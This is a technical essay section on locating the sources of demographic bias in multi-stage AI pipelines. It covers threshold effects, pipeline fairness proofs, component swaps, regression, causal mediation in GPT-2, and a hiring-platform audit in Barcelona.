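Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower because of a bias in the embedding. The two curves overlap almost completely, and a random member of group A outscores a random member of group B only 56 per cent of the time. The effect on decisions depends on the threshold:

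| Threshold (standard deviations above A's average) | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.61 |

The ratio worsens as the threshold rises because the curves fall steeply at their ends, where a small shift removes a large share of the few people above the threshold. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, so an auditor who reported only that gap would conclude that the strictest threshold was the fairest.

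The middle row is close to ordinary hiring. In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's data, the average job posting attracted 233 applicants, and about 36 (15 per cent) passed the first screening. A vendor's audit at a lenient threshold therefore offers little reassurance to an employer who uses a strict one.

### Stages that compare people with each other

So far, each person's result has depended only on their own score. In many pipelines, it also depends on who else is being considered. For instance, a reranker orders the documents it receives, and a language model may pick the best of five CVs.

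Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, prove that shortlisting people and then choosing from the shortlist can be arbitrarily unfair even if each stage is fair by itself. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able, and each appears on half of the shortlists. Ana's shortlists contain only weaker candidates, while Ben's always include someone stronger. If the second stage picks the strongest person on each shortlist, it will choose Ana whenever she is shortlisted but will never choose Ben. An audit of each stage would find equal chances of reaching the shortlist and correct comparisons within it. To prevent this, the first stage has to give similar people similar chances of being shortlisted and of facing each kind of competitor.

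Competition between tasks creates another problem. Dwork and Ilvento's example is a website with space for one advertisement. Suppose a job advertiser bids for half of the women and half of the men, but a seller of household goods outbids it for 60 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. If the two advertisers choose people independently, the job advertisement reaches 20 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men. The job advertiser could restore parity by bidding more for women in general, but it could still fail to reach mothers, for whom the household seller bids most, and a test that compared only women and men would not detect this.

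In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) distinguish local fairness, which applies at every stage, from global fairness, which applies only to the final selection. Requiring local fairness can make the final selection less precise, a loss they call the price of local fairness. In their experiments, this loss was generally smaller when the selector knew people's group membership from the first stage. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also cite an algorithm by Blum and colleagues (2022) that satisfies equal opportunity across a whole pipeline.

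Making individual components fairer can still make the whole system fairer. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) found this in a study of recommender systems with several components, as summarised in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023). The proofs show only that this improvement is not guaranteed.

### Swapping one component at a time

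To find which component causes a disparity, a developer can replace one component, keep the others, and measure the final gap again. The developer must be able to run the pipeline with a substitute, but does not need access to the original component's weights or training data.

A single swap can give a misleading answer if the components interact. The WinoBias experiment described earlier, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues changed both the word vectors and the training data of a coreference system, shows how. These are the F1 gaps on sentences that require knowledge of the world:

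| | Original task data | With a gender-swapped copy added |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 21.3 | 5.9 |
| Debiased GloVe | 7.9 | 1.1 |

Switching to the debiased vectors reduced the gap by 13.4 points with the original task data, but by only 4.8 when the data were already balanced. Balancing the data reduced it by 15.4 points with the original vectors and by 6.8 with the debiased ones. The effects of each change alone add up to 28.8 points, more than the entire gap, but both changes together reduced it by 20.2, so the interaction is 8.6 points.

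The split depends on the order of the changes, so it would be wrong to attribute 13.4 points to the vectors and the rest to the data. One convention, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and assigns 9.1 points to the vectors and 11.1 to the data. This is a reasonable way to share responsibility, but the 8.6 points come from the combination. The gap probably depended on both vectors that encoded gender and data that rewarded their use, so removing either one closed most of it.

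The toxicity experiment by Steed and colleagues had the opposite kind of interaction. Removing either pre-training or all comments with identity terms left much of the original pattern of bias, but removing both left almost none. Either source alone was largely sufficient to produce the pattern. With even a few mentions of a term in the task data, a model without pre-training showed the same biases as the pre-trained one. An auditor who tried only one change at a time might have wrongly concluded that neither source contributed to the bias.

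Swapping one embedder for another requires retraining any classifier that uses its vectors, and results vary between training runs. The new embedder may also be better or worse overall, which changes error rates for reasons unrelated to bias. Replacing a retriever changes who reaches the classifier, so the classifier's pass rates may change even though its weights do not.

### Random initialisation and regression

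A developer can also train two copies of the same network on the task data, one starting from the pre-trained weights and the other from random weights. This requires the network's design, the task data and enough computing power, but not the pre-training data. If a disparity appears only in the pre-trained copy, the pre-trained weights probably contributed to it.

The result is harder to interpret if the random version is much less accurate, as it was in Steed and colleagues' test on toxic comments. Their test on biographies allows a fairer comparison, because accuracy fell only from 86.3 to 80.4 per cent. In that test, the pattern of disparities stayed nearly the same.

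But the most serious source of error in this comparison is that pre-training and task data can contain the same bias. Web pages and the biographies used for the task both describe surgeons mostly as men, so a model can learn the association from either. If the gap remains in a model trained without pre-training, the task data were enough to produce it, but the pre-trained weights might have been enough as well.

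Researchers can use regression to try to separate the effects of the pre-trained model and the task data. They predict the final gap for each occupation or group from a measure of the pre-trained model and a measure of the task data. This requires the system's outputs, the task data and enough access to the pre-trained model to measure its associations, but no retraining. In addition to the regression on final gaps described earlier, Steed and colleagues ran one on the model's associations after fine-tuning. The task data explained almost all of the relationship between the associations before and after fine-tuning.

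A shared cause is also a problem here because it makes the two predictors rise and fall together, and a few dozen occupations may be too few to separate their effects. Measurement error makes this worse, because the share of women in a dataset comes from an exact count, whereas an upstream score depends on templates and word lists. When one of two related predictors is noisy, regression tends to attribute part of its effect to the more precise one. A small upstream coefficient may therefore partly reflect a poor upstream measure.

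The most reliable way to deal with a shared cause is to change the association in one source while leaving it unchanged in the other.

### Causal mediation inside the model

Swaps treat a language model as a single component, whereas causal mediation analysis identifies the parts of the model through which a group term affects the output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the method from research on treatments. A drug may affect patients directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In a language model, the group term corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

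In one example, the model continues the text "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6

To find one neuron's indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the text but sets the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". If this alone raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the text to "man" and holds the neuron at its "nurse" value.

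Vig and colleagues applied this method to versions of GPT-2. On prompts about occupations, the average total effect was 112 for the small version and 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the effect comes from training. On WinoBias sentences, changing ten of the small version's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Among individual neurons, those in the word embeddings and the first layer had the strongest effects.

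A large total effect can reflect grammar as well as stereotype, because "he" is the expected pronoun after "man". A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1 in the example above. The neurons the method finds may therefore handle gender in general, and disabling them could also make the model's grammar worse.

Testing parts one at a time can mislead inside a model, just as it can in a pipeline. Vig and colleagues found that the sum of attention heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3 per cent. But *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports clear interactions between some pairs of components, and introduces a method that searches for the most influential set. On WinoBias, they compared this joint search with picking the heads that had the largest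 individual effects. With a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 small, the two methods produced almost the same proportional change in the bias ratio (0.115 and 0.111). In Llama 3.2 1B, the change was 1.007 with the joint search and 0.358 with the simpler method. Their gender tests covered models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how strong such interactions are in much larger ones.

Mediation analysis requires access to the model's internal values and the ability to change them, which rules out most commercial models. Replacing these values artificially can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore describes its results as changes in output under controlled replacement, not as natural causal pathways.

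The method shows where an association acts in a trained model, but not whether it came from pre-training or fine-tuning. Comparing the model before and after adaptation can help distinguish the two. Sivakumar and colleagues found that attention heads behaved almost identically when a model continued a text and when it answered a prompt. Only the three most active of the 1,024 heads differed noticeably. This fits their finding that bias survives prompting, but similar activity alone does not prove that these heads cause the bias.

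### What a deployer can still test

Organisations that buy their components usually cannot see the pre-training data, and often cannot see the model either. Galdón-Clavell audited one such system at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, where staff search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue. The vendor did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, so the audit used about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

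Overall, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's shortlisting rate was 0.76 times men's for full-time jobs and 1.03 times men's for part-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the matched candidates but 14.6 per cent of the shortlist, which implies that matched women were less than half as likely as matched men to be shortlisted. In healthcare, the shift between matching and shortlisting favoured women.

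These tests need only records of who reached each stage, but they cannot identify the cause of a disparity. The data included no qualifications or work experience, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the staff. Barcelona Activa did not record the search terms, the filters (which could include sex and age) or the profiles that the platform left out. A deployer can start recording search terms and filters without the vendor's help, but may need that help to record the excluded profiles.

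Comparisons between stages also miss people who never enter the process. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with official statistics and found that workers aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force, were absent from the data. Even before the first search, software may extract less information from some CVs than from others. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether this happens with particular document styles or languages.

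Audits should be repeated because their results can change. In Barcelona, the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved in the same period, which would have halved the gap even if the ratio between men's and women's rates had stayed the same. A deployer should therefore track both the gap and the ratio.

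To narrow down the cause of a disparity, a deployer can send pairs of CVs that differ only in the name through the whole pipeline and note the first stage at which their results diverge. The deployer can test the later stage without the retriever by giving it a fixed shortlist and changing only the names. In a RAG system, the deployer can also run the language model with and without documents, and use the linear relation described earlier to estimate how strongly the retriever's bias affects the answers. Repeating the tests at several thresholds or shortlist lengths would show whether a small difference in scores becomes a large one in decisions.

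A deployer that trains the final classifier can also test for a shared cause by removing or reversing an association in the task data, retraining, and checking whether the gap remains. A remaining gap points to the pre-trained model or to indirect clues still in the data. Trying a second pre-trained model with the same edited data helps to distinguish these, although two models trained on similar web text may have the same bias.
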